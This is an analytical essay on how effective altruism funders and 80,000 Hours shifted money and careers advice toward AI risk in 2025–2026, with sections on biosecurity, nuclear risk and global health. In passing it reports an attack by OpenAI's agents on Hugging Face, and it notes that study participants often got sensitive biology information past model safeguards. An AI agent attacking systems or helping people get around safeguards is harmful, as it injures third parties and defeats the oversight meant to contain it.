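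In a post written soon after the decision, a young reader who had moved from clinical medicine to biosecurity with help from 80,000 Hours advisers complained that the organization had not warned or consulted people like her. She argued that a few months' notice would have given Probably Good time to prepare and student groups time to change their courses. Someone replied that 80,000 Hours was independent and did not owe anyone a vote, and that an early warning would have done little beyond softening the shock.

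Barnes said he had talked to many people about how the job board should fit in, so there had been some consultation. But Messinger said the charity had been discussing the change for more than a year, so it could have given the smaller advisers a few months to prepare without delaying anything important. Someone who believes AGI may arrive within five years does, however, have good reason not to spend a year on a public consultation with people who mostly disagree.

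### What happens to its reputation if AI disappoints

Harnes asked what would happen to the charity's credibility if AI levelled off at an impressive but not transformative point. Koehler admitted that its reputation might suffer. She wrote that a plateau would probably be worse for the charity's impact but better for the world, and that she would still feel good about having said what she believed. The charity would also tell its readers that a career plan built on fast AI progress was a bet. Another commenter thought people always forgot how much credit the charity would earn if it turned out to be right.

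This is a good but incomplete reply to Harnes. A careers adviser that hides its main belief to protect its reputation is not worth much, but a charity can also lose trust by overstating its evidence. One commenter, David, thought 80,000 Hours had done so by citing a Metaculus forecast in support of AGI by 2030. David pointed out that an AI could meet that question's criteria by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person. None of this requires completing a task that takes days or weeks, or learning a new job as fast as a person would.

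Bowerman agreed that the Metaculus question was a mediocre stand-in for AGI. He had included it to show how far forecasts had moved. His original strategy document had footnotes on the definition, but he cut them from the Forum version to save space. David was largely reassured. Still, most of the movement read the version without the caveats, and over the rest of 2025 the Metaculus date moved later by more than two years.

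AI has not stalled since then, so Harnes's fear remains untested. The charity has had to withdraw only its headline, "AGI by 2030".

### Conditions for turning back

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours said it planned to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong. One commenter wanted a firmer commitment, a promise to return to its broader work if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. Such a promise would have reassured people in other causes that the focus on AI would end if there turned out to be no emergency.

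80,000 Hours does not appear to have published any such signs. Its strategy page, even after the January 2026 revision, still contains the original sentence saying that it plans to identify them. 80,000 Hours considered publishing no external review in 2025 because it was not raising money, and the review it published that September left out future plans and opinionated reflections. The half-year update that followed covers staff, programmes and targets. In May 2026 80,000 Hours wrote that its strategy would change if it no longer thought that making advanced AI go well was the most pressing global problem, but that is true of any cause-impartial organization and gives outsiders nothing to check. The charity may have an unpublished list.

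Shifts in AGI forecasts are one argument against binding promises. If 80,000 Hours had promised in 2025 to reverse its decision once it thought AGI more likely to arrive after 2030 than before, it would have had to do so in January 2026. Programmers were just then discovering what the new coding agents could do, and by the summer most forecasters were shortening their timelines again. An organization that rebuilt itself with every such swing would achieve very little. But the commenter had proposed conditions based on investment and test results, which did not swing in the same way and would not have triggered a reversal.

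The January revision also shows that the strategy depends little on when AGI arrives. The charity kept its reasons and goals, and the strategy it published four months later allows for AGI as late as 2040. If the strategy makes sense with AGI in 2040, the absence of AGI in 2030 is no evidence against it, and the commenter's test would have required the charity to reverse its decision for a reason it doesn't accept. This position is defensible, since the risks would be as large in 2040, but it weakens the claim that short timelines forced the decision. The charity gave short timelines as its reason for moving quickly, and it has not slowed down since adopting a later date.

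A test of 80,000 Hours' own results would be more useful. The charity said it might reconsider if there were evidence that its work was having little effect, and it already counts placements from its job board and headhunting. It could have said how many people it expected to move into AI work by the end of 2026, and what it would do if the actual number were much lower.

A critic later accused 80,000 Hours of treating the search for the best cause as finished. Koehler answered that people and organizations have always had to aim at some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. She is right that nobody can constantly compare all causes, but an organization that has settled on such a goal needs a way to notice when that goal is no longer the best one.

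Of its critics, 80,000 Hours has moved furthest toward Geoffrey Miller, who thought it had not gone far enough. He objected to the phrase "making AGI go well" because he saw no credible way to do that. He thought 80,000 Hours had done great harm by encouraging talented people to join AI companies, which kept racing while their new safety staff made them look responsible. He wanted it to campaign to shut AGI development down. Koehler replied that she was much less pessimistic than Miller about AGI and more pessimistic about persuading the whole world to stop, but that research on how a pause could work would fit the new strategy. 80,000 Hours had also mentioned in its announcement that people could do a lot of accidental harm at AI companies.

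After the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, the podcast's hosts were themselves questioning jobs at AI companies and discussing a pause. The break-in had changed their advice within weeks, without any published list of warning signs, though they had not adopted Miller's view that safe AGI is impossible for centuries.

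## How funders moved money toward AI

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of the AI risk work that 80,000 Hours encourages people to do. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, took over its grants for AI safety and biosecurity in early 2025, around when 80,000 Hours announced its new strategy. She had previously led its work on global health and farm animals, according to her Coefficient Giving staff profile.

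### What Coefficient Giving committed to AI

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it said it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year and had committed $352 million in August alone. August was unusual, but if the year's total is $1 billion, the other eleven months will still average about $59 million each, twice the monthly average for 2025.

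Its total giving also grew in 2025, by more than half to over $1 billion, according to Berger. That implies it gave around $650 million in 2024. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, by Lucas Moore (2026) of Giving What We Can, gives the same figure for 2024. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities.

| Year | AI commitments | Total giving | AI share |
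|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | About $650 million | About 26% |
| 2025 | $351 million | A little over $1 billion | About 35% |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion, projected in September | At least $2.1 billion | About half at most |

The 2026 total is the sum of the AI projection, the more than $150 million for biosecurity, and the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has promised for GiveWell's recommendations. It excludes grants for farm animals and other causes, which would raise the total and lower AI's share.

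AI commitments grew by $183 million in 2025, about half of the growth in total giving. AI's share of the budget rose, and funding for all other causes combined also grew.

The AI figure is too low in some ways because it excludes biosecurity, and AI policy is not among its three headings, although Coefficient Giving has a team working on it in Washington. Moore estimates that about half of Coefficient Giving's 2025 giving, or roughly $500 million, went to catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's own figures for AI and biosecurity total $416 million, about $85 million less. Some of the difference is probably AI policy, but Moore's shares are so rough that rounding could explain most of it.

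It may also be too high, because some of the largest grants cover several years. In 2026 Coefficient Giving promised more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, and $50 million over two years to Kairos, which runs field-building programmes. Those grants add about $188 million to the commitments, but only about $83 million a year to what the three organizations can spend. If Coefficient Giving counts the full value of each grant in the year it is awarded, its commitments could fall in 2027 even if it remains just as interested in AI.

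Spending on technical safety research grew fastest. Berger puts it at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. If the larger totals include those sums, spending on the rest grew by about 60%, from $122 million to $194 million.

Some of this was catching up. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving, said on the EA Forum that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back and that it had struggled to hire technical ones. He also said the team had looked for good projects it had missed and found surprisingly few that were ready for funding. So a funder whose timelines hadn't changed might also have given more in 2025, once it had the staff.

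Berger attributes the 2025 increase more to research progress than to AGI timelines. Better models had made experiments on AI safety more practical, so the field was now short of money and people rather than promising lines of research. The team responded by inviting applications through Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025). The request did mention timelines, saying that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, a much looser forecast than the "AGI by 2030" that 80,000 Hours was using at the time.

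### Larger grants and faster decisions

In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise sharply that year. His grantmakers could give more to organizations they already funded or help found new ones. A new organization takes much more staff time per dollar at first, but it can absorb far more money later. Berger preferred founding new organizations if the two conflicted, and wrote that he hoped to be ready for larger growth in 2027 and 2028. By September 2026, AI commitments were on course to nearly triple.

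Between those two statements, Coefficient Giving changed how it approved grants. In the spring, two of its staff led a project to speed up the process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. Grantmakers also spend less time investigating and skip steps that used to cause delays, especially when a proposal is clearly above the funding bar.

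Under the new process, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's proposed institute 12 days after first talking to him. Tsimerman, who holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wanted the institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports that the institute aimed to hire 10–30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30–100 by that September.

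The grants also became much larger. Coefficient Giving made more than half of all its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. The grant was $160 million, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed to AI in all of 2024. Epoch AI's three-year grant raised its annual support to almost $23 million, from an average of under $8.5 million over the previous four years, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity.

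Redwood Research is the other established grantee that Coefficient Giving holds up as an example, partly because Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described Redwood as running on a $36 million grant, which could be an earlier grant or about one year's share of the $70 million.

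Coefficient Giving encouraged these organizations to ask for more money. Its staff suggested higher salaries and bigger budgets for computing power, so that nonprofits could compete with AI companies for researchers. In September it launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to found new AI safety organizations. According to Astral Codex Ten, it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization, with more for exceptional teams. Coefficient Giving thinks many of the best founders now work at AI companies.

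Coefficient Giving now invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. This could create a conflict of interest because it also funds work on AI policy, so it will give away any shares it receives. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the shares will go directly to that charity, which buys bednets, so by default neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will profit from these investments.

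These changes suit a funder that thinks time is short, but they make mistakes more expensive. The technical safety grants of 2025 averaged less than $800,000, so a grantmaker who misjudged one lost little. Resolution's grant is as large as 200 of those combined. One or two people can now approve most grants. Grants to Redwood and Epoch AI, which have track records, are less risky than grants to an organization that has just opened. Coefficient Giving says it still rejects many proposals, including good ones. Nobody can yet tell whether its choices have become worse, because most of the large grants are less than a year old.

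### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated in March that only 30 to 60 people in the world made AI safety grants, and expected them to be directing over $1 billion a year soon, or roughly $17–33 million each. Hazell is a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker who wanted more people to take up the work.

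80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* argues that there are so few grantmakers that much of the new money could take years to reach anyone. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, such a delay would waste much of the time in which the money could help. Its author used to work at Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours' main funder, so the article does not independently confirm Hazell's view, but Favaloro's account of earlier years supports both.

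Hiring is harder for Coefficient Giving than for most foundations. Berger wrote that some of the people it tried to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, doing safety work that seemed about as useful as grantmaking. He planned to add about 70 staff in 2026 across all causes and was considering higher pay. Three of the longest-serving staff who worked on broad AI strategy, Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, had left in 2025. He was glad that other organizations were now doing such research, but he wanted people who could turn it into funding plans.

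Very large grants are partly a response to this shortage, because they move more money per hour of a grantmaker's time. They also favour organizations that already know how to use tens of millions of dollars. A small group with an unusual idea can still apply to Project Tailwind, but it needs a grantmaker with time to understand the idea.

### Shorter timelines or more donors?

Coefficient Giving gave two reasons for spending sooner, and they lead to different grants. It thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and it expected new donors to bring much more money into the fields it funds.

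A funder worried mainly about short timelines would move faster on AI than on anything else and look for work that produces results quickly. A funder expecting new donors would move faster in every cause those donors might support, and would build organizations able to use the donors' money in two or three years. Training managers and opening offices would suit the second funder but be of little use to the first if AI transformed the world in 2028.

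Coefficient Giving planned for both short and longer AGI timelines. It had Claire Zabel's short-timelines team, but it also funded growth that only makes sense if AGI is several years away, such as Epoch AI's three-year expansion. In March, Berger still described a diversified approach, with no single theory of how to make AI go well.

Berger spent most of his career at Coefficient Giving on global health, and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. For several years he had half expected progress to slow. By early 2026 he took short timelines more seriously, having seen how much better the people who held them had predicted events, though he noted that bubbles also form when people extrapolate from recent growth. Neither he nor Oehlsen came up through the AI programme, which makes it less likely that the shift merely reflects the preferences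 of people who had always favoured AI.

Timelines seem to explain only part of the increase, because funding also grew outside AI, where arguments about AGI do little to explain the growth. The $1 billion promised for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 is nearly three times what Moore thinks Coefficient Giving spent on all global health in 2025. By the end of November, however, Coefficient Giving had funded only about $373 million of GiveWell-recommended grants. Moore also reports that the budget for Basnak's careers and effective giving programme tripled to about $30 million a year.

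In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026), Otis Reid, who leads the global health side, attributes the increase mainly to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's long-standing wish to give faster, without mentioning timelines. He thinks this is wise because money will do more good now than when more funders are competing for the same opportunities, and because charities need time to grow.

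The couple's wealth makes the wish hard to fulfil. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, the assets of Good Ventures at about $10 billion, and donations in fiscal 2025 at just over $600 million. At that rate they were giving away about 3% of their wealth a year, and the fortune kept growing. A lack of money had therefore not limited the AI programme, and its budget could triple without cuts elsewhere.

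The expected new donors are mostly people who became rich from AI companies. Stan reported in September that Berger expected them to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic did so in November, according to allAfrica's *Could Donated AI Wealth Plug SA's HIV Spending Gap?* (2026), and OpenAI is expected to follow in 2027. Berger's figure is a model-based estimate for all causes, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety.

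AI safety organizations that expand in anticipation of this money are taking a risk. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies has come to depend on the companies' own market value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, a list of questions for a strategy summit, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted thought the chance was "not that low". Chen also suspected that the existing funders, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, had much of their wealth invested in AI.

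The only holding with a published value was Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, which he had moved into a nonprofit vehicle. Forbes India estimated it at $500 million, or about 2% of the couple's wealth. The stake has presumably grown since, and other investments may depend on AI too. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because AI safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That is reasonable if slow technical progress causes the crash, but less reassuring if investors lose money while the models keep improving, because AI safety organizations would then be laying off staff when their work was most needed.

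### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and smaller funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million for 89 organizations in its 2025 round. An EA Forum user who sorted those organizations by cause estimated that $29.4 million, or 86%, went to AI.

The user read each organization's website and assigned it to one or two causes. The lowest estimate for AI, $28.2 million (82% of the total), includes only organizations that clearly work mainly on AI. The highest, $30.6 million (89%), also includes the full grant of every organization that does some AI work. The $29.4 million figure is the average of the two. About 7% went to biosecurity, less than 1% to other catastrophic risks, and the rest to a mixture of causes that included longevity, forecasting and mathematics.

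The estimate for 2025 is solid enough, since even large errors about individual grantees would leave AI far ahead. The trend is harder to establish because the user had not analysed the earlier rounds in the same depth, though they believed the fund had once spread its money more widely, with more for nuclear risk and general resilience to disasters. Many grantees had also turned to AI in the previous year or two, and the user classified them by their recent work. Some of the shift toward AI therefore happened inside organizations that the fund already supported.

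The fund also had more good applicants than money. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) writes that as one of its recommenders he struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, found plenty in 2024, and found still more in 2025, many of which were growing beyond what the fund could support. Even after spending more than the required hours, he could not seriously investigate all the promising applications, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. Grants of this kind averaged about $385,000, so the shortage of evaluators affects small funders as well as Coefficient Giving.

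Other funders are smaller still. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million, roughly 1% of Coefficient Giving's AI commitments for the year, for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) promised a final decision within eight weeks and argued, as 80,000 Hours had, that the time left to have influence was running out.

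### AI's share of the whole movement's money

For several years the movement had no up-to-date count of its spending. In 2025 an EA Forum user updated a 2022 spreadsheet that combined the public grant records of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and other funders. The user concluded that total grants had fallen steadily since the collapse of FTX, and that AI and other longtermist causes were crowding out global health.

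Other users soon found problems with the 2025 data. The author had doubled GiveWell's first-half grants to estimate a full-year total of about $195 million, but GiveWell expected to grant $350 million. Open Philanthropy publishes many grants late, and its database may have lacked as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The spreadsheet also left out Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy, which advise wealthy donors. The author added better figures and withdrew some of the conclusions. In the new version, total funding no longer fell, and GiveWell's stayed roughly steady.

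The figures for complete years did not show money moving from global health to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, grants for global health fell by 9%, while those for longtermist causes fell by 13% and those for animal welfare by 23%. The longtermist category combines AI with other risks, but a breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants alone showed that AI gained while the other risks stayed about level. Because grants are reported to the database late, anyone who uses it to judge 2026 will probably underestimate AI funding again.

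Moore surveyed more than 70 organizations, which reported moving about $2 billion in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024. In 2025, roughly 50% went to global health, 30% to catastrophic risks, 10% to animal welfare and 5% to climate change. The share for catastrophic risks was up from about 20% in 2024, an increase from around $240 million to around $600 million.

Coefficient Giving accounts for all of that increase. The movement's other donors did not shift toward AI in 2025, at least as measured by what they gave. They gave about $100 million to catastrophic risks in both 2024 and 2025, while their total giving rose from about $550 million to about $1 billion. The share for catastrophic risks therefore fell from about 20% to about 10%, mostly because GiveWell raised twice as much as in 2024 and spent it all on global health.

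Moore calls these shares a rough look, made with help from the AI model Claude, and the spreadsheet behind them is private. The survey counts only money that went to projects an impact-focused evaluator had recommended or funded. It omits several funders that did not share their figures, including Macroscopic Ventures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which probably still moves more than $10 million a year. These omissions make AI's share look smaller than it is.

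The rise from 20% to 30% is also probably overstated. In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI and $30 million to biosecurity. Other funders added about $100 million, bringing the sum to nearly $300 million, or a quarter of the $1.2 billion total. Some of the gap between 25% and 30% may come from counting commitments in one figure and payments in the other, but the true increase could be closer to five percentage points than ten.

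## What happened to biosecurity and nuclear risk

Biosecurity means preventing and preparing for dangerous outbreaks of disease, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. The field lost a source of careers research when 80,000 Hours turned to AGI in 2025, but by September 2026 Coefficient Giving was funding it at five times the 2024 level. Nuclear risk lost the same source of research without a comparable increase in funding, and its financial problems had begun years earlier.

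### Where the new biosecurity money went

Coefficient Giving gave $30 million for biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by September. When it asked for proposals in spring 2026, it expected to give over $100 million for the year.

Biosecurity funding roughly kept pace with AI funding. For each dollar that Coefficient Giving committed to AI, it gave about 18 cents to biosecurity in 2024, 19 cents in 2025 and 15 cents in 2026. The 2026 figure is based on biosecurity grants for only part of the year but a full-year projection for AI, so the true ratio may not have fallen.

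Coefficient Giving announced these totals without listing recipients, but its spring call for proposals gives a good idea of what it wanted to fund. Much of it was protection against any pathogen that spreads through the air. Coefficient Giving had already funded ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators for critical infrastructure workers, and Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops protective equipment and ways of disinfecting air. In the call, it invited projects such as air filters made from household textiles. Equipment like this would help in an ordinary flu pandemic and also against mirror bacteria, which might spread throughout the environment.

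It also wanted to fund screening of synthetic DNA orders, tests of whether AI models can help people make pathogens, and attempts to break AI companies' safeguards. Its policy grants had included the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which works with scientists around the world on a response to mirror life. Money was also available for fellowships, training, and individuals who wanted to move into the field.

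Some work it had previously funded now fell outside its core priorities. In mid-2025, Open Philanthropy listed a $3.43 million grant to SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material from sources such as waste water. In the 2026 call, Coefficient Giving said it was much less likely to fund this kind of detection, along with rapid diagnostics, germicidal ultraviolet light and treatments that doctors could adapt to any pathogen. It gave no reason in the call. People can stockpile masks within a year or two, while a new class of treatment takes much longer, so the choice would suit a funder that wants results soon.

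In October 2026 the British government committed £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccines. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more, according to the government statement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, though mostly as computing, free use of their models and technical help. The government also hopes for philanthropic money.

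### Why AI raised the priority of biosecurity

Coefficient Giving expects AI to increase biological risk in two ways. AI could make it easier for malicious people to develop new weapons, and advanced AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to do harm. Coefficient Giving treats mirror bacteria as a separate danger because well-meaning scientists could create them without help from AI.

Biological attacks are very rare, and the usual explanation is that few people have both the desire and the skill to carry one out. AI might supply the skill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that experts disagree about how much this matters, largely because there has not yet been an AI-assisted attack for researchers to study.

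The models do very well on written tests and help novices do much better on them. A coauthor of the 2026 laboratory trial described below wrote for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Nearly 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

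AI models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, leading experts averaged 22%, novices using AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55–61% unaided, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Laboratory work is harder to learn from a chatbot. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

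So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

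Hong and colleagues warn against treating this as an estimate of the worst case. They tested models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, later reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Better models could correct bad advice more easily than they could make up for a novice's lack of practice, so the trial is a weaker guide to the next few years than its headline result suggests. The trial also left out obstacles a real attacker would face, because the researchers supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory.

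In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in January 2026, a guest argued that AI is most dangerous when it helps people with moderate skills and resources, so novices may not be the biggest worry. Coefficient Giving seems to share the guest's concern, as its call asked for tests of whether AI can help experts.

AI companies had taken precautions before anyone ran the trial. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model to stop people using it to build weapons. A month later OpenAI said it expected its next models to reach the "high" level in biology in its safety framework. OpenAI defines that level as "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" who want to create biological or chemical threats (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*). Google also tightened its precautions that year. The three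 companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training.

The trial's participants used Claude Opus 4 and other models with the safety classifiers off, and got no significant benefit. This doesn't show that the precautions were a mistake, because Anthropic wanted to rule out a danger and the trial couldn't exclude a 2.6-fold improvement.

By September 2026, AI companies were testing more heavily for biological risks and vetting users who wanted access to advanced capabilities. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that a large bioweapon incident was possible within a year, but he gave no probability. The evidence justifies more spending on defence but is much too limited to estimate how likely an attack is.

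### What 80,000 Hours kept and what it left to others

80,000 Hours still ranks engineered pandemics near the top of its list of top problems. They were third in January 2026, behind power-seeking AI systems and extreme concentration of power, according to a copy of the list in Small Wars Journal (2026). 80,000 Hours thinks AI and biological risks would plausibly remain the top problems even for someone who cared only about people alive today, if that person expected AGI as soon as 2030.

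In its 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours promised to keep advising people on how to make biosecurity go well in a world with transformative AI. It had revised its material on biological and nuclear risks in 2024, and it added an update on mirror bacteria because the problem seemed especially pressing.

By March 2026, 80,000 Hours had stopped investigating problems unrelated to the effects of advanced AI, and it warned readers that its views on those problems would probably go out of date. People who want to prevent laboratory accidents or natural pandemics can still read its older articles, but 80,000 Hours probably won't notice when the best opportunities change.

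By late 2026 nobody appears to have started the biosecurity careers service that 80,000 Hours had invited others to set up, and it is less clear whether anyone has started one for nuclear security. People who want to enter biosecurity have other routes. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a 2026 guide, recommends fellowships and a course from BlueDot Impact, and urges members of student groups to persuade older professionals to change careers. Coefficient Giving funds some of those career changes. These routes help people who have already chosen biosecurity, but none offers the kind of research that 80,000 Hours used to do on which jobs matter most.

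### Nuclear risk lost its main funder before the turn to AI

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours revised its problem list and made nuclear weapons part of great power conflict. It described this as consolidating related issues, on the grounds that nuclear risks are a major part of the most worrying wars between great powers. The new heading fits a nuclear war between the United States and China better than one between India and Pakistan, or a nuclear attack by terrorists.

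Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues had already fallen from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, according to *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question from about 2022 that uses figures from a database of peace and security grants. The fall may have been less steep, because funders may have reported some of the later grants after these figures were collected.

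The MacArthur Foundation gave roughly $100 million to the nuclear field from 2015 to 2020. After a review in late 2020 it decided to end its programme early, and closed it in 2024 after a final round of about $30 million in grants. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* says that the foundation's grantees had significantly reduced nuclear risk, but that it could see no "line-of-sight" to its goals of a stronger nuclear regime by 2025 or an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, an account by one of the grantees, gives the same kind of reason. Neither mentions AI as a factor, and MacArthur made the decision about four years before 80,000 Hours changed its strategy.

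MacArthur had been the largest foundation left in the nuclear field. Its evaluators followed ten established organizations that received flexible support as it wound down its nuclear funding. Nearly half found some replacement money, but most still worried about keeping up their work, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

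Some of the funders who then stepped in have ties to effective altruism. Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge founded the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with another funder, PAX sapiens. In January 2026 the consortium awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects, chosen from nearly 500 applications. Longview helped fund ten of the 12, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). They included work on crisis communication, the verification of arms control in space, and the Chinese nuclear programme.

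The consortium's first funding round was about a third of what MacArthur gave in an average year from 2015 to 2020. The consortium planned a second round for the spring, and its members can also fund projects separately, so total funding must be higher.

The turn to AI may help explain why nobody in the movement reversed the collapse in nuclear funding, though it didn't cause the collapse. Replacing MacArthur's nuclear funding, which averaged about $17 million a year, would take less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving is on course to give to AI and biosecurity in 2026. When Coefficient Giving announced its expansion that September, it mentioned growth in AI, biosecurity, global health and farm animal welfare, but not in nuclear risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave less than 1% of its 2025 money to catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity.

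A cause-impartial funder could also have declined to fund nuclear risk work because it doubted the work was tractable. MacArthur's exit made nuclear risk more neglected, which should raise its priority, but MacArthur left because it doubted that its grants could achieve its goals. The movement's funders haven't published a comparison that settles whether the added neglectedness outweighs the doubts about tractability.

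### Do these fields need people who doubt short timelines?

Rocky, the commenter who wanted 80,000 Hours to stay as it was, argued that if transformative AI is five years away, nuclear and biosecurity experts need to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believe that timeline. A careers charity that talks mostly about AGI will reach fewer of the people who don't believe it.

Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours mostly agreed that the work remained important. He said that people sceptical about AI could keep using the charity's older material, and that people in nuclear safety and biosecurity would benefit from thinking about how short timelines might affect their work. His point about the older material was reasonable in March 2025, but it gets weaker each year that the charity doesn't update those articles.

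There is also a practical reason to want sceptics of short AGI timelines. RAND (2026) recommends nine safeguards against biological attacks that use AI, including early warning, better ways of tracing who was responsible, and rapid response to outbreaks, but cautions that some will take years to build. Sceptics have more reason to start such projects, which will then be ready if AGI comes later than the movement expects. This matters more because Coefficient Giving's 2026 priorities put early detection by sequencing and the tracing of attacks outside its core areas.

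People don't have to accept short timelines to get biosecurity funding. A respirator stockpile is useful whatever its founder thinks about AGI, and Coefficient Giving invited applications from anyone. It had noticed that people with exciting proposals often waited too long to ask for funding, so the field could probably use a recruiter who reaches people uninterested in AI. Nuclear work is short of money instead. The consortium could fund only about one application in forty, and a new careers service would be sending people into a field that already can't pay many who want to work in it.

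## What happened to global health and animal welfare

Coefficient Giving's largest published pledge of 2026 went to global health. By the end of November it had pledged $4.5 billion through 2028 to programmes that GiveWell recommends, and it gave shorter AI timelines as one of its reasons. Its AI grants were on course to pass $1 billion for the year. In animal welfare, grants for farm animals kept growing, but several smaller fields had lost their biggest funder in 2024.

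### GiveWell's grants and the aid cuts

GiveWell raised $415 million in 2024 and directed $397 million to programmes (GiveWell, 2025). In 2025 it raised $616 million, about 50% more, but directed only $427 million (GiveWell, 2026). GiveWell's reporting year runs from February to January, which may be why its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) puts the amount directed slightly lower, at $418 million. It estimates that the 2025 grants will save 86,000 lives, counting only grants mainly intended to prevent deaths.

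Donors kept supporting global health in the year that 80,000 Hours turned to AI, and gifts to GiveWell's three funds doubled from $234 million to $479 million. GiveWell found it harder to find and check enough good grants than to raise money, since it raised $189 million more than it directed. Some of the surplus probably arrived too late in the year to spend, and some will pay for GiveWell's own staff.

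Meanwhile, governments were cutting foreign aid. In Somalia, the cuts had closed health facilities and mobile clinics or reduced their hours. On GiveWell's advice, Coefficient Giving gave the charity Concern Worldwide $3 million to support these services and treat malnourished children. GiveWell expected the grant to prevent more than 550 deaths. In the first half of 2026, GiveWell committed over $400 million, of which about $50 million, or roughly an eighth, went directly to gaps that the aid cuts had left in family planning, HIV treatment and malaria prevention. GiveWell says the cuts affect many of its other programmes too.

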